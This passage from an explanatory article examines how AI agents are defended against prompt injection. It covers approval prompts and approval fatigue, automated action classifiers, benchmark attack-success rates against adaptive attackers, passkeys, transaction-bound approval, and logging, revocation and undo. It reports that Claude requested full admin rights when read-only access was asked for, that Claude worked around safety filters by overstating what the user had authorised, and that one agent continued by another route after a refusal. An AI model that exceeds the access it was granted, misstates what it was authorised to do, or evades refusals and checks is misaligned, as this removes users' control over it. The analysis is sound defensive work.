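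OpenClaw is a less clear example of this pattern. SecurityScorecard's researchers blamed what Constantinescu calls "convenience-first defaults", but Censys says the program accepts connections only from its own machine by default and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. If Censys is right, each control page became reachable from other machines only after someone changed a setting or added a connection.

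Many people had a reason to open the page to the internet. On a laptop, the owner can view a local-only page in the browser. A rented server usually has nobody at the keyboard, so the owner needs a way to connect from outside. About half of the installations that CyberDesserts counted in March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies. Opening the page to the internet is quicker than learning to set up a tunnel, just as removing Jupyter's password was quicker than finding it. A secure default would therefore have to include a protected way to connect remotely that works as soon as the owner installs the software.

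## Approval prompts, filters and stronger logins for agents

Some tasks require access that can also cause harm. Maria's agent needs permission to change a firewall rule to update the supplier's address, and the same permission lets it enter the wrong address. Console makers faced this problem long before agents existed, and they usually handled it by asking the user to confirm the action.

### Why consoles ask for the password again

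Many consoles require the password again before an especially dangerous change, such as adding an administrator. The session cookie shows only that someone logged in earlier, so the console checks that someone who knows the password is there now. A hostile page that forges a request can't supply the password, and neither can a thief who copied the cookie or a visitor who sits down at Maria's unlocked computer. The prompt also gives Maria a chance to notice a change she didn't ask for.

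Agents usually have a weaker version of this check. The agent's software pauses and shows Maria a prompt, and she clicks a button to approve the action. She doesn't have to prove who she is, so the protection depends on her reading the prompt.

Browser makers learned how unreliable that is. Akhawe and Felt analysed about 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. For warnings about faulty certificates, they clicked through 70% in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The wording and layout probably mattered, although the two browsers also had different users.

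### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

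That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

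Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). People refused only six that auto mode allowed. If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have caught

937 + 6 = 943

of the 1,053, so the person would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, and they reviewed programming commands rather than web forms. People might be more careful with their own firewall, but they would have to be far more careful to match the automated check.

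Smaller studies describe the same habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed its 16 participants, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, while three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. People chose to write these reports, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

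### Fewer and more specific prompts

Putting the agent in a sandbox can reduce prompts by limiting the files and network connections it can use and requiring approval only when it tries to go beyond those limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this removed 84% of Claude Code's prompts. But testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts won't be enough if people still can't see what matters in each one.

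An agent can also ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently read plans more closely, though many rejections probably reflect a disagreement about how to do the job rather than a danger the user spotted.

People also need better options than "once" or "always". *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, which offers permissions with limits and doesn't ask again while the agent stays within them. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action and give stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

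Plan approval wouldn't fully protect Maria, because her agent writes its plan before it reads the supplier's new address. Asking her just before the agent presses Save would be more useful. The prompt should show the old address, the new address and the page the agent took it from, because "Allow the agent to submit this form?" gives her almost nothing to judge by. If she saw that the new address came from a visitor's comment and not the supplier's own text, she would have a reason to refuse. If someone had altered the supplier's page, though, the prompt would still look right, and she would have to phone the supplier to find out.

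SPIDES comes close to this design, because it interrupts only when an action breaks one of its rules about untrusted or private data.

Auto mode instead gives most decisions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic says the classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

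Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would normally include changes to a company's firewall rules.

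Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If Maria refuses a new address, the software should therefore block every way of adding it, not just the click she refused.

### Training and filters

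Training and filters are meant to stop prompt injection before a user has to approve an action. Training teaches the model to stick to its user's task when a page contains instructions to do something else. Filters are programs separate from the model. Some inspect the text it is about to read, and others, such as auto mode's classifier, inspect the action it is about to take.

Simple versions of these defenses do poorly. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Telling the model the rule is not enough either, since 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded against Hossen's written instruction.

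Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives much better results for current models. Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether each attack had worked. It also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run a test in July, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. That test included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex.

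| Test | Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Trajectory Labs, tools and browser | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
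| Trajectory Labs, tools and browser | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Trajectory Labs connected every model to the browser through its own software, without the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser products. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't apply to ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI also updated Codex's automated reviewer soon after the test.

The system card reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that covers programming, tool use and desktop control. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic, compared with 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. These results are weak evidence of how secure Gemini in Chrome is, because it has further protections, such as limits on the sites an agent may use.

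Attacks could still succeed despite a score of 0%. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts cover only 110 scenarios.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When a request to Fable 5.1 touches on cybersecurity or biology, a safety filter may pass it to an older model, and this made prompt injection easier. It happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

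### When the attacker adapts

Anthropic's browser test was also limited because its attackers developed their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used the same text on the newer ones. A real attacker could study the current product and keep revising the text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Zverev and colleagues cite this work as a reason to rely on fixed rules instead of filters and training.

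The 12 defences were not the combined safeguards that Anthropic uses now, so the study doesn't show that Anthropic's 0% is wrong. But the system card contains a similar comparison for programming agents. Gray Swan ran two automated attackers against Fable 5.1 in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. The second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks:

| Fable 5.1, programming | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
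|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts without filters | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Successful attempts with filters | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Scenarios broken at least once with filters | 18 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because both attackers had trained on the scenarios used to score them. All of the stronger attacker's successes without filters also came through the older fallback model. Filters still cut the attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters. With 200 attempts, however, it succeeded at least once in almost every scenario.

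Fable 5.1 did much better at desktop control, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. For browsers, Anthropic had earlier tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The newer browser test used different attacks, so the fall from 1.4% to 0% doesn't measure progress.

A model's benchmark score can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Anthropic's report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

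### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, and that each attempt is independent, meaning that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In figures VentureBeat reports for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, success would be nearly certain within 40. Fable 5.1's 29 successes in the browser test also fell in just 10 of the 110 scenarios, when independent successes would have been spread across about 26.

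For one target, then, the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate it, if the attacker learns from each failure.

An attacker who doesn't care about the target has an easier job. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of victims is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

and this average doesn't depend on independence. A 1% rate might be tolerable for an agent that summarises public pages. It is high for one that can open a firewall, since the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

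### Passkeys protect the login

A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's device. To log Maria in, the site sends a random challenge, and her device signs it after she confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. The site doesn't email her a code that an agent could find, so the attack on Comet could not have stolen a login code if the account had accepted only passkeys.

But a passkey protects only the login, like the second factors that cloud providers now require. Hossen notes that after login, each request from an agent in the signed-in browser arrives authenticated as the user.

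Requiring Maria to log in again for each action wouldn't help much either if the login proved only that she was present. She might touch her security key because the agent prompted her to, without knowing what she was approving.

### A fresh check for one transaction

European payment rules tie each approval to a particular payment. The bank must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the approval code works only for that amount and recipient. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows.

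Their system, Agent Step-Up, puts a separate gateway between the agent and the service. If Maria's firewall used it, a rule change would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks the gateway to save the new rule, and the gateway stores the request.
2. The gateway writes a description from the stored request and sends it to Maria's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears separately, marked as untrusted.
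3. Maria compares the description with what she wanted and approves it with a passkey.
4. The gateway carries out the stored request, and nothing else.

The third step is the weak point, because the passkey signs the request without displaying it. Maria has to trust that the page on her phone shows the rule she is signing.

No people took part in the tests, so the results don't show how well Maria would do. A simulated approver compared each description with the task. Misleading descriptions got past it 54% of the time when the agent wrote them and 3% when the gateway did. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's descriptions and 98% when given the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

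Using a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, because the benefit came from who wrote the description. A separate device should matter more if an attacker has taken over the computer, since the prompt there could no longer be trusted.

A simulated human approver still gave in to repeated requests 45–60% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues therefore want limits on how often an agent can ask for approval. None of the seven agent programs they could test for such limits imposed one within a single run.

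A fresh check suits rare actions with a few details the user can judge, such as a payment, a new administrator or an access grant. The service in Hossen's study did not require a new login before granting access. Requiring a passkey would have kept the agent from finishing alone, though some users would have approved the request because the agent urged them to. A fresh check doesn't suit reading, because an agent can open hundreds of ordinary messages before leaking private email, and no one would want to approve each one.

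### Logs, revocation and undo

When prevention fails, the damage depends on how soon someone notices. David C advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. An attacker will probably need several tries to make an injection work, so repeated failed actions can be an early warning.

Maria's firewall can't provide all of this. If the agent uses her account, the firewall logs every change under her name. Only the agent's own log can show that it read a stranger's comment just before it changed the rule, and that log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. Approval records are also poor at present. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent programs, and none produced one that an outsider could verify.

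Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude and found cases in which Claude worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The figure includes only the cases the monitors detected, so the true share could be higher.

Revocation means withdrawing access the agent has, or has given to others. Logging out is often not enough, because an access grant or webhook of the kind Hossen studied keeps working after the agent's session ends, as does a new administrator account. Maria would need one page that lists all of these and lets her cancel them at once. The cancellation must also apply to tasks already running, as the audit of OpenClaw showed.

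Undo works best for settings. Some network equipment lets an administrator apply a change, then restores the old settings unless the administrator confirms within a few minutes. This protects people who accidentally lock themselves out, and it could also limit an agent's mistakes if a human administrator, not the agent, has to confirm the change.

The attack tests above count an attack as successful even if the user could reverse it a minute later, so they don't measure how much harm logs, revocation or undo would prevent. How much these measures help depends on the action. If Maria notices a stranger's address in her firewall after an hour, she can restore the old rule in seconds, but she can't take back the files the stranger has already copied.
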